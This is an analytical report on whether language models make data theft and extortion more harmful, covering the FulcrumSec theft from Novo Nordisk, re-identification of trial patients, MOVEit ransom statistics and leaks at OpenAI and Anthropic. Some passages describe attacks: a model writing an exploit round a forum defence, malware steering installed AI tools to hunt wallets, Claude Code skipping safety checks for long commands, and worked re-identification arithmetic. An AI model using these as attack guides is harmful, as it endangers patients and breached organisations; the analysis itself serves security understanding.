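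The estimated time saved had grown from 3–5 years to 10, while the price had fallen from $25 million to a few million. If the offers were real, the gap between the two prices shows that the original owner had more reason to pay than any buyer. But a group that had found no buyer would also have had good reason to claim it had received offers. Publishing the data earned FulcrumSec nothing directly, but it showed future victims that the group carries out its threats.

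How much a competitor could gain from the files is also disputed. The site Ransomnews, quoted in Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*, argued that a trained model, unlike a customer database, does not lose value when it leaks, and that a rival would inherit "capability, not just records". This is plausible for general tools, such as a model that recognises changes in cells. But at least one of the three samples was built for Novo Nordisk's internal data, so a rival without similar data would get less from it. A promising molecule also still needs years of laboratory work and trials in patients, and a company that sold a drug based on stolen files would risk being sued by their owner.

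### Why the company may have refused

Novo Nordisk has not publicly explained its decision, but two facts made payment less attractive. It had already disclosed the break-in, so it could no longer keep the theft secret. A second extortionist, TheUSERS007, also claimed to have stolen data from the company and demanded $50 million, according to HIPAA Journal (2026). Novo Nordisk has not confirmed that theft and reportedly paid neither demand. If a company believes two thieves may hold its files, paying one does little to reduce the chance of a leak, however well that thief has analysed the contents.

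Lawsuits were likely even if Novo Nordisk had paid, because a payment would not have undone the break-in. FulcrumSec had called the company's security "absolutely catastrophic", a phrase Uren suspected was meant to attract class-action lawyers. A proposed class action in a New Jersey federal court now accuses Novo Nordisk of negligence in protecting patients' and employees' health information, according to Law360's *Novo Nordisk Sued Over Data Hack Tied To Extortionist Group*. One refusal cannot show whether this kind of pressure raises payments in general.

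FulcrumSec said it would not publish the personal details of physicians and employees, the trial patients' records, or data about software that controls machinery in the company's factories. It called this a "harm-reduction strategy". To withhold these records, the group has to find them among hundreds of thousands of files, so the strategy also depends on its ability to sort the files. The group still has the data and could sell it or make a new demand.

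### Whether outsiders can identify the trial patients

On the day it disclosed the theft, Novo Nordisk told its trial participants that it did not think anyone could identify them from the stolen records, which were pseudonymised. The letter (Novo Nordisk, 2026) explains that the records contain a random code instead of a name and that the intruders did not get the information linking codes to names. The records may also include each person's sex, year of birth, test results, health data, body mass index (BMI), and habits such as smoking and drinking.

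DataBreaches accepted that the thieves did not have the list of names but saw two ways someone might identify patients later. Another intruder or a dishonest employee could steal the list, or someone could match the records with other data. The company was also still investigating when it gave its assurance about the list. FulcrumSec claims that it had access to Okta, the service that manages staff logins, and that the company never noticed.

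Matching works because few patients share the same combination of ordinary details. About 11,000 of the 11,500 records came from SELECT, a trial of whether semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, prevents heart attacks and similar events. If these patients were born in 40 different years and divided evenly by year and sex, they would form 80 groups of about 138 people. Splitting those groups evenly by 15 BMI values and three smoking categories would give 3,600 groups of about three people. One or two test results would then usually single out one record. Real patients are not spread evenly, so those with unusual values are easier to pick out than this suggests, and those with common values are harder.

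To put a name to a singled-out record, the thief needs another source that contains both the name and some of the same details. An acquaintance may already know these. Suppose a man's former wife knows that he joined SELECT and dropped out because the drug made him ill. She also knows his birth year, whether he smokes and roughly what he weighs. DataBreaches reported that about 1,067 participants stopped treatment because of adverse events, meaning medical problems during the trial. That is an average of about 13 people in each of the 80 groups by sex and birth year. Dividing them further by three smoking categories and five weight ranges reduces the average to less than one. She could probably find his record with a spreadsheet and read his other test results.

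The company's claim that no third party could identify participants is therefore too strong if she counts as a third party. The claim is reasonable for a stranger who has only this file. A stranger who also has a second stolen collection, such as a hospital's patient records, would have a better chance of identifying participants, though not as good a chance as she would. Names and birth years would be easy to compare, but a patient's blood pressure or cholesterol varies between visits, so the trial's results may not match the hospital's. A program can allow for such differences, but it will then produce more false matches.

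Novo Nordisk could have made its records safer by storing less precise values. If it had recorded birth decades instead of birth years, and grouped weight into three ranges and smoking into three categories, the 11,000 patients would have fallen into 72 groups of about 150. But researchers need exact test results to judge whether a drug works, and those results could still single out individual patients.

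### What language models add to re-identification

Software can match tables of numbers without a language model, but a model helps when the details that identify a person are in prose, either in the stolen record or somewhere on the internet. A patient might write on a forum that she joined a trial of a weight-loss drug after a heart attack and quit because of nausea. Older software would struggle to connect that post with a coded record, but a model can extract the facts and compare them.

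In the 2026 experiments by Lermen and colleagues, the agent correctly named 67 per cent of the Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 per attempt, and appeared to identify some of the interviewed scientists. Neither result applies directly to a clinical trial. The forum users had written about their jobs and interests, and each was known to have a LinkedIn profile that the agent could find. The scientists had described their own research, which may be unique to one person. A row of test results contains no such details, and most patients have probably never written publicly about their trial.

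The last difference has a large effect. Suppose one in 100 of the 11,500 patients, or 115 people, has published enough to be found. At the Hacker News success rate, an agent would name 77 of them. The thief does not know which patients have written anything, so the agent would have to try all 11,500 records. That would cost $11,500 to $46,000, or about $150 to $600 per correct name.

The agent would also wrongly name some of the other 11,385 patients, who cannot be found. If it did so for one in 100 of them, it would produce about 114 false names, more than the number of correct ones. Lermen and colleagues reduced this problem in their cheaper method by letting the model answer only when it was very confident. But they could set that threshold because they knew the right answers for their test accounts, and a thief with the trial records has no such answers.

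An extortionist who sent threats to everyone on that list would mostly be writing to people who had never taken part in the trial. Someone interested in a single patient would need only one correct match, and could avoid the problem by starting from the person's name and looking for their record. A politician's medical history, for example, may already be partly public through interviews and news reports. A model could collect those details and compare them with the stolen records for a few dollars.

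## MOVEit and the payment record: whether breaches now cost victims more

Novo Nordisk refused to pay FulcrumSec, but other victims may have responded differently. If using language models to read stolen files makes extortion more profitable, victims should have begun to pay more often, or to pay larger sums, once capable models became cheap. The 2023 theft of files from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, is a baseline from before that change.

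### The MOVEit theft

Organisations use MOVEit to send one another large files, such as payrolls and pension records. In late May 2023 Cl0p, an extortion group, began exploiting a zero-day in the program, meaning a flaw its maker did not know about. The group copied files from as many servers as it could, encrypted nothing, and demanded money from the organisations whose data it held. Lawfare reports that 2,773 organisations were affected. Many had never used MOVEit themselves, but a supplier had used it to handle their data. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 90 million people in the stolen files.

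About 2.5 per cent of the organisations paid, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Coveware negotiates with extortionists for victims. It belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and so gains when companies restore their files instead of paying.

That share would mean about 70 payers. In July 2023, with nearly 400 victims confirmed, Coveware thought Cl0p could earn as much as $100 million, according to SecurityWeek's *MOVEit Hack Could Earn Cybercriminals $100M as Number of Confirmed Victims Grows*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clop Could Make $100m from MOVEit Campaign* gives the full range as $75 million to $100 million, or $1.1 million to $1.4 million for each of 70 payers. But Coveware also said that payers had paid several times the average ransom of $740,144. If "several" means at least three, either there were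 no more than about 45 payers or the total was higher than the forecast. Cl0p's real income remains unknown.

MOVEit was the third of five thefts in which Cl0p used the same method. The table gives Coveware's estimates for all five.

| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | close to 20% |
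| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | no estimate | among the lowest of the five |

The MOVEit attack hit about 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere attack, but only two or three times as many victims paid. Coveware notes that many MOVEit victims could work out what Cl0p had copied without the thieves' help. The files stolen in the Cleo attack were not very sensitive.

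The Oracle theft had neither of these drawbacks for the thieves. Victims generally could not reconstruct what Cl0p had taken, and the data were often commercially sensitive. A thief who had read the files could have told victims what was in them, which they badly wanted to know. Even so, few victims negotiated. Coveware says companies had learned that paying achieves little, because they still have to notify regulators, customers may still sue, and the thief may keep a copy. These problems remain however well the thief understands the files.

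Nobody outside Cl0p knows how much of the MOVEit material the group read. Having one person spend a week reading each organisation's files would have taken about 110,000 hours and cost $3.3 million at $30 an hour, which three more payments of $1.1 million would have covered. As with the Novo Nordisk files, the harder part would have been recruiting the readers, here 55 discreet people working for a year. Using a language model would have avoided the recruitment, but it would not have changed the victims' reasons for refusing to pay.

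### Fraud that nobody traces to its source

Besides demanding ransoms, criminals can use stolen data for fraud, but older evidence suggests that large thefts often led to little of it. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the 24 largest breaches reported in the news media between January 2000 and June 2005. It found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three breaches, and of new accounts opened in victims' names after one. It found no clear evidence of identity theft after 18, and had too little information to judge the other two.

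The GAO warned that the full extent of the harm was unknown. When a criminal takes out a loan in someone else's name, the victim seldom learns where the criminal got their data, and thieves may hold data for a year or more before using it.

The same uncertainty applies to MOVEit. Suppose that 1 per cent of people suffer identity fraud in an ordinary year and that the stolen files added another 0.1 per cent. Among 90 million people, that would be 90,000 extra cases on top of 900,000. At $500 each, the extra cases would cost $45 million, more than half of the low estimate of Cl0p's income, yet nothing in any single case would show that it came from MOVEit. We therefore cannot tell from a low count of detected fraud whether the thieves never read the data or used it unnoticed. Cheap analysis would make much more difference if they never read it.

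### Payment rates up to autumn 2026

Extortion payments are better recorded, because negotiators know which of their clients paid. Coveware, one such negotiator, publishes a separate payment rate for cases where thieves stole data without encrypting anything. The figures below come from its own clients. The third-quarter 2025 figures appeared in TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and the 2026 figures in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The payment amounts cover all cases, with or without encryption.

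| Quarter | Share paying after theft only | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 19% | $140,000 | $376,941 |
| October–December 2025 | about 25% | $325,000 | $591,988 |
| April–June 2026 | 15% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| July–September 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

The 15 per cent was a historic low, and Coveware regards the later rise as normal variation. Swings of this size could easily be chance, because the percentages are based on few cases. The industry shares that Coveware published for the second quarter of 2026, such as 17.2 and 14.1 per cent, are consistent with a total of 99 cases, and those for the last quarter of 2025 with 111. About a third of the 111 involved no encryption, so a payment rate of 25 per cent among them means roughly nine payments. If three of those nine victims had refused, the rate would have been 17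 per cent.

Thieves' income can also rise while the payment rate falls, if each payer pays more. Multiplying the share of all clients who paid by the average payment gives the thieves' average takings per victim. For Coveware's clients this was about $250,000 in the second quarter of 2023, when 34 per cent paid. It fell to about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025, then more than doubled to roughly $210,000 a year later, though the payment rate hardly changed over that year.

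Better use of stolen files could explain that rise, but so could a different mix of victims. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 200 employees at the end of 2025 and 750 in the second quarter of 2026, and bigger companies can afford bigger ransoms. A few payments also distort the averages. In the second quarter, the average payment was more than 12 times the median, mainly because of large payments to Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms. Its members phone lawyers and pose as IT support, and some have walked into offices and copied files from computers.

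Coveware attributes the payments to the threat of exposing sensitive legal records and does not mention AI analysis. Such analysis might raise ransoms for law firms in particular, because their files are dense prose, which language models read well. But a lawyer probably doesn't need a detailed summary to see the danger of exposing a client's confidential information.

GuidePoint's negotiators saw the opposite trend. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that half of GuidePoint's 18 clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, and just under 21 per cent of 29 paid a year later. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average across all clients, including those who paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Only nine clients paid in the first period and six in the second, so this decline is no more reliable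 than Coveware's increase.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put ransom payments in 2025, the latest full year available, at about $820 million. The number of incidents rose by 50 per cent that year, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Chainalysis estimated that 28 per cent of victims paid, with a median payment of $59,556, more than four times the previous year's. That median is well below Coveware's figures, probably because many small victims pay without hiring a negotiator. The $820 million total may still rise as Chainalysis links more payments to criminals.

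The number of listed victims has also risen sharply. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the groups' own websites listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter. GuidePoint counted 2,760, up 75 per cent in a year.

Part of this rise may come from more victims refusing to pay, since those who pay mostly stay off the lists. If the paying share fell everywhere from 50 to 21 per cent, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, the lists would grow by 58 per cent with no increase in attacks. At Coveware's rates, which fell by only about three percentage points over the same year, they would grow by about 4 per cent. Some entries are also old. A group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from earlier attacks.

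### Why Akira earned less

Ransomware groups' income can change a lot for reasons unrelated to reading stolen files. GuidePoint Security compared the payments to two leading ransomware groups in the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using data from TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency.

| Group | Payments, first half of 2025 | Payments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Akira | 78, worth over $42 million | 39, worth $8.7 million |
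| Qilin | 65, worth $26.8 million | 43, worth $19.9 million |

Akira's average payment fell from about $540,000 to $223,000. (GuidePoint prints $413,000 for the earlier period, which is Qilin's average and does not fit Akira's own totals.)

GuidePoint traces Akira's successful year to one flaw in SonicWall equipment, which staff use to log in to a company's network from outside. SonicWall issued a fix in August 2024, but Akira had collected login details from devices that customers had not yet updated. Akira kept using those details well into 2025, even against devices that had since received the fix. It had also stolen the secret values that generate one-time login codes, so the second login step did not stop it. GuidePoint saw no comparable campaign by Akira in 2026.

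Qilin never depended on a single flaw. The number of victims it listed doubled, from 326 to 659, but the number of payments it received fell by a third. The average payment rose slightly, to $463,000. GuidePoint suggests that many of these attacks did too little damage to make victims pay. In its experience, companies pay when attackers have destroyed their backups and the companies have no other way to recover.

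Akira's income fell by more than Qilin earned in the entire earlier period. A change of that size from one flaw in one product could hide a moderate gain or loss from AI analysis, so total ransom income is a poor test of whether the analysis works.

Hinton reports GuidePoint's estimate that payments to ShinyHunters, which steals data without encrypting it, average about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Cl0p's latest campaign exploited Windchill, a program in which manufacturers keep product designs, and the group had named about 71 victims by late September. GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments from that campaign. It attributes the difference to the kind of data stolen, because regulators put more pressure on victims that lose customers' personal details than on those that lose engineering files.

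Engineering files are harder to understand than customer lists, so cheap AI analysis should help a thief more with them. If it made stolen designs much more useful for extortion, the Windchill theft would be a likely place to see the effect. The absence of confirmed payments suggests that understanding the files was not the main obstacle to extortion, though Cl0p might still sell the designs privately, and some payments may not have been confirmed yet.

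### What ransom figures leave out

Ransom totals measure what organisations paid, but much of the harm falls on the people in their files. That harm can rise as payments fall, because thieves often publish the data of organisations that refuse to pay. If 25 of every 100 victims pay, as after the Accellion theft, the thieves can publish the files of the other 75. At MOVEit's payment rate, they can publish the files of almost all 100. Anyone can then run a language model over the published files, including a stalker or fraudster who had no part in the theft. Refusing to pay may be good policy because it makes the crime less profitable, but a lower payment rate doesn't show that fewer people were harmed.

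Paying would not have reliably protected these people either. When police took control of the ransomware group LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data the group had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through Klue, whose software connects to other companies' sales systems. According to Coveware, someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Then Silent Ransom Group's chat logs leaked, revealing the identities of several victims that had paid to keep their breaches out of the news.

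Gangs also steal from each other, so even one that means to keep its promises can't guarantee that a rival won't get the files. In September 2026 ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's website, claimed to have taken its internal logs and private keys, and demanded money and a public apology.

Cases like these give victims less reason to believe a thief's promises, so even a detailed account of the stolen files puts less pressure on them to pay. The payment record suggests that this distrust has grown while thieves have become better able to read what they steal, and the two effects at least partly cancel out.

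### What breach-cost surveys add

Victims of a breach also lose money that never reaches the thief. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million among 602 breached organisations, a record and 12 per cent more than the year before. Detection, internal escalation and lost business made up 63 per cent of that cost. According to IBM, AI-driven attacks became 56 per cent more common and added an average of $1 million per breach, while defensive AI and automation saved $1.93 million. IBM sells security software with AI features and promotes it alongside these findings, so it has an interest in both the added cost and the saving.

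Even if the figures are accurate, they leave most of the rise unexplained. Suppose AI-driven attacks now account for half of all breaches. After a 56 per cent increase in their share, that means they accounted for 32 per cent the year before. If each AI-driven breach costs $1 million more than other breaches, the extra 18 percentage points would add $180,000 to the average, about a third of the increase of roughly $535,000. A smaller share would explain less of the increase.

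The comparisons don't isolate the effect of AI either. A company often cannot tell whether its attacker used a model, and it may look harder for signs of one after a large breach. Companies that use AI for defense may also have better-staffed security teams, which would reduce their losses anyway. IBM describes AI attacks as faster and more precise, and mentions reconnaissance, phishing messages and adapted malware. None of these involves reading stolen files, so the extra $1 million is not an estimate of what AI analysis of stolen data costs victims.

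*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by another security vendor, Sophos, found no collapse in payments. Among victims with encrypted data, 48 per cent had paid, close to the four-year average of about 50 per cent. The average cost of recovery was $1.7 million, up 11 per cent. Coveware warns its clients about the limits of paying, which may help explain why so few of them pay. Sophos's payment figure also covers only victims with encrypted files, who have more to gain from a working key than victims of theft alone have from a promise not to release their data.

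Encryption still appears to be the stronger form of pressure. Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, and Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler tactics with more predictable results. If reading the files had made theft alone much more profitable, criminals would have less reason to return to those tactics. GuidePoint does see theft-only extortion becoming more common, but mainly because it is cheaper and attracts less attention.

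### Faster extortion of the same kind

*LLMs & Ransomware*, a report from the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, also concludes that language models speed up extortion without fundamentally transforming it. The report, which covers cases up to December 2025, finds that attackers can work faster, at greater volume and in more languages, but it identifies no new kind of attack. For example, a Russian-speaking thief might not recognise "Fatura" as the Turkish word for an invoice, while a model can search a whole collection of stolen files for debts or trade secrets in Turkish, German or Japanese.

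Some criminals have built such searches into their tools. The malicious program QUIETVAULT looks for AI tools already installed on a victim's computer and instructs them to search for cryptocurrency wallets and sensitive settings files. In mid-2025 a ransomware operation called Global Group advertised a chat feature that it said would analyse a victim's revenue and past public behaviour and tailor its messages accordingly. An advertisement to other criminals is weak evidence that the feature works, and SentinelLABS itself warns that researchers know very little about how attackers use models. They rely mostly on AI companies' reports and occasionally on traces that victims find.

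Faster attacks can still change who gets attacked. GuidePoint's report for the third quarter of 2026 cites a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 395 in all. Hinton reports that GuidePoint expects more losses at organisations that were once too small or obscure to justify a person's time. Each of these attacks may use familiar methods and earn the attacker little, but a town's school or dental practice would not have faced it before.

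Uren says criminals can respond to falling payment rates by using AI in two ways. The INC and Lynx ransomware groups use it to break into more organisations, so that they need a smaller share of them to pay. FulcrumSec uses it to press each victim harder. The first approach clearly increases the number of victims. It is not yet possible to tell from the payment figures whether the second works, because FulcrumSec accounted for only 4 per cent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, too few to move Coveware's averages unless the group won an exceptionally large payment.

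The growing number of groups may itself hold payments down, because victims have no reason to believe a new group's promises. Pogorelec reports that 117 groups listed a victim that quarter, 42 of which had not been seen doing so before. SentinelLABS thinks language models are speeding up this fragmentation by making it easier for newcomers to start.

### Victims who read their own files faster

Victims can use the same models. After thieves exposed more than a terabyte of a global company's files, its law firm, Reed Smith, used AI to extract names and passport numbers from 10,000 sensitive documents. The firm's *AI compresses six months of data breach analysis into days* says this took two days, compared with an estimated 600 to 800 hours by hand, and produced fewer errors. However, the firm is promoting its own service and gives no error rates.

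The estimate comes to about four or five minutes per document, so ten reviewers would have needed seven and a half to ten working days. European law gives a company 72 hours after learning of such a breach to notify the authorities, and requires it to warn people at high risk without undue delay. A list ready in two days can reach people while they still have time to replace a passport or watch for fraudulent loans. The two days do not include the time needed to choose the 10,000 documents from the terabyte.

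A victim knows better than the thief what its files mean, which contracts have expired and which projects failed, so it can more easily recognise an exaggerated threat. If a gang claims to hold every employee's medical records, the company can have a model search the copied folders and may find only a list of dental appointments. MOVEit victims could often establish what had been taken without Cl0p's help, which helped weaken the gang's position.

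However, a company can't tell which files the thief copied just by reading them. It needs records of who opened or transferred each file, and victims of the Oracle theft generally lacked the means to reconstruct what was taken. Without such records, a company that reads all its files can establish only the worst case for what the thief might have.

The breached company also has a harder task than the thief. An extortionist who misses 200 of 10,000 stolen passports loses almost nothing, because the other 9,800 are just as effective as a threat. If the company's model misses the same 200, their owners may get no warning.

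Reading the stolen files faster also doesn't always give a company reason to refuse the demand. A company that learns within two days that the files are harmless can ignore it, but one that finds evidence of bribery will know the threat is real, perhaps before the thief has noticed the same emails.

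## What leaks from OpenAI and Anthropic gave away

An AI company's most valuable files contain know-how that a rival or foreign government can use without any payment from the company. The distrust that discourages extortion victims from paying therefore doesn't protect AI companies from this kind of theft.

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI's discussion forum

In early 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technologies. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two unnamed people who knew about the break-in. According to its story, republished in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, the intruder learned details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. ITPro's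 *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intruder apparently took no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. Even if no such files were taken, employees discussing a new technology would normally mention how it works and how well it performs.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not contact the FBI.

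Some employees disagreed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was less worried about theft. Asked in June 2024 whether her company's latest technology could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, she answered, "No, probably not".

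The executives' reasons for silence fit a theft of customer records better than a theft of research. Whether the intruder took customer data doesn't affect how much the research was worth to a rival. A private individual can also sell what they copied or have it stolen by someone else. The FBI might have helped check who the intruder was. But Aschenbrenner mainly feared a future theft by a capable state, and no public evidence links the stolen discussions to a rival's product or a later attack.

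### What a model could find in years of messages

An archive of workplace messages is hard for a person to read because it is long, repetitive and full of shorthand. Suppose 400 employees each write 25 messages a working day for three years. That makes 7.5 million messages, or 300 million tokens at 40 tokens per message. At five seconds per message, a person would need about 10,400 hours to read them, more than five years of full-time work. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices, GPT-6 Luna could process the whole archive for $30 and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra for $3,000 or more.

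An intruder in 2023 could search an archive of staff messages for words like "password" and read whichever discussions looked interesting. Questions whose answers were spread across thousands of messages, such as which experiments had failed, were much harder to answer. Researchers publish their successes more often than their failures, but they tell colleagues about both. An AI model could collect every mention of an abandoned idea, with the reasons people gave for dropping it. If a rival planned 20 experiments at $500,000 each and learned that six had already failed elsewhere, it could skip those six and save $3 million. But the reasons for those failures might not apply to the rival's own models, since an idea that fails on a small model sometimes works on a large one.

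A model could also identify the experts on a subject by noting whose answers settle arguments about it. That would help a recruiter, and would help a spy even more if the same messages showed who was in debt or angry with their manager. The model might work out a password from a colleague's hint ("same as the old cluster, with the new year"). It could also list the launch dates and hardware purchases that people mention in passing.

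All this applies only to messages the intruder copied. If the OpenAI intruder took a handful of discussions, someone using AI to analyze them today would learn little more than a person did by reading them in 2023.

Later archives are probably richer. In *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, Gizmodo reports that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described a company that runs on messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. In October 2026 outsiders got into such messages at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security startup, had AI agents look for a way in, and they found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that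 the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached Slack messages, meeting notes, and details of pay and job offers, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude (AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026)). It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed the access the same day. A same-day response could still be too slow to stop a thief, because a 100-megabit connection can download the 300 million tokens in the example, about 1.2 gigabytes, in under two minutes. However, chat services often limit how fast an account can download.

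A company that considers the loss of such an archive minor assumes at least one of four things: that the few messages that matter are too hard to find among the rest, that only a specialist could interpret them, that scattered fragments are harmless, or that old messages lose their value. Several leaks and thefts in 2026 provide evidence for checking these assumptions.

### Whether volume hides what matters

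On 26 March 2026 Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone in the system it uses to publish its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and that anyone who knew how to request the files could get them without logging in. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

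Most of the files were discarded images, banners and logos. The files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft blog post about an unreleased model. The draft used two names for the model, Claude Mythos and Capybara, according to Quartz. It described a new tier that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, the largest tier Anthropic sold at the time.

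People soon found one draft among nearly 3,000 files. A Fortune reporter found the collection, and two security researchers separately assessed it at the magazine's request. A person who glances at one image a second can get through 3,000 in 50 minutes, so reviewing the files didn't require AI. AI could have helped more with finding them, since coding agents can search the web for exposed storage and spot patterns in file names. Competitors learned that a stronger and more expensive model was coming, but not how to build one.

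Five days later Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. An update included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed program customers run with the code its programmers wrote. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's storage of about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. VentureBeat reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, had posted a link by 4:23 a.m. New York time, and that thousands of developers were analysing the code within hours.

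One engineer reading 500 lines an hour would need about half a year to read the roughly 500,000 lines of leaked code. A thousand engineers could divide it up and finish in an hour, so a large crowd can read a large volume of material without AI. A thief who wants to keep a theft secret cannot recruit a crowd, but can now use a model. At ten tokens a line, the code is about 5 million tokens, which would cost 50 cents to read with GPT-6 Luna or around $50 with GPT-6 Astra. Both leaks were much smaller than the terabytes that extortion groups take, so they are weak evidence about collections of that size.

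### Whether only a specialist can interpret the material

Claude Code consists of a language model and a "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. Among other things, developers learned how the harness deals with a model's limited capacity for text. An agent that works for hours fills that capacity with old commands and their results, so the harness has to shorten what it keeps. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three stages. The harness first cuts down stored tool results. As the conversation approaches the limit, it writes a structured summary of 20,000 tokens. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation, then adds back the current plans and recently used files, with up to 5,000 tokens from each file.

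A competitor's engineers could copy that method in an afternoon, though they might have arrived at something similar anyway. Claude Code was already on customers' computers in compressed form, with the instructions to the model readable as plain text. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it. InfoQ thought the original names and comments still made a real difference to anyone reading the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) treated the roadmap, dozens of finished but unreleased features, as the new information. One of these features would let the agent keep working in the background while its user was idle.

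Within hours of the leak, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, began rewriting Claude Code in Python with a tool built on Codex, OpenAI's competing AI coding tool. Jin said that the rewrite kept the architecture without copying any of Anthropic's code, and that a basic version worked but much remained to be done. More than 50,000 people bookmarked the project within two hours of its publication. Jin had used 25 billion tokens in Claude Code the previous year, so this case shows that AI can help an expert work much faster, but not that anyone could have done it.

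The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's legal remedy. The company sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests for copies of the code, according to a running compilation by pete-builds (2026), while developers translated the code into other programming languages to avoid the requests. Copyright generally protects the code as written but not the methods behind it. That distinction mattered less when translating half a million lines took a team many months.

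It is hard to find a competitor that clearly benefited. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex and Claude Code had grown more alike by September 2026. Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its vocabulary for hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands. But users write plugins and hooks themselves, so OpenAI could have learned both from public instructions. Codex had also gained a safety check that resembles a layer in Claude Code's permission system. OpenAI may have drawn on the leak for this check, or the two teams may have solved the same problem in the same way.

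Axios's prediction that the leak would not sink Anthropic has held up. By June, strong demand from businesses had helped to raise the company's valuation to $965 billion, above OpenAI's, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). The higher valuation does not rule out a real loss of the kind VentureBeat described when it called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property".

Some harm followed, and most of it required no understanding of the code. Criminals exploited the publicity. Within 24 hours, they had set up fake copies that installed password-stealing software, Trend Micro found. A more direct danger is that attackers can see from the code where the safety checks are. Within three days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI had found that Claude Code skipped its checks when a command had more than 50 parts, according to pete-builds. An attacker who found the same flaw first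 could have used it against Claude Code's customers.

Non-specialists had more trouble with statements about Anthropic's models. According to the code, version 8 of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for an earlier version. *Inside Claude Code* took this to mean that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions. The difference could also come from a training run that went wrong, or from a harder test. Only someone who knew which tests Anthropic had used, and whether it kept that version, could tell which explanation was right. The journalists didn't have this information, and a language model that read the same line wouldn't have it either.

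The same limit would apply to more sensitive code. In the summer of 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that this code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). The researchers started from a flaw in the image software of OpenAI's public user forum. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an attack that one of the forum's defences blocked, and Claude Opus 5, released the next day, found a way round that defence. A mistake in the staff login system then let the researchers take over an employee's account.

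Deutscher dates the break-in to June, while International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) says it began on 23 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of the researchers' report and paid them $6,500. No harm is known to have followed, since the researchers wanted to demonstrate the weakness rather than use the code.

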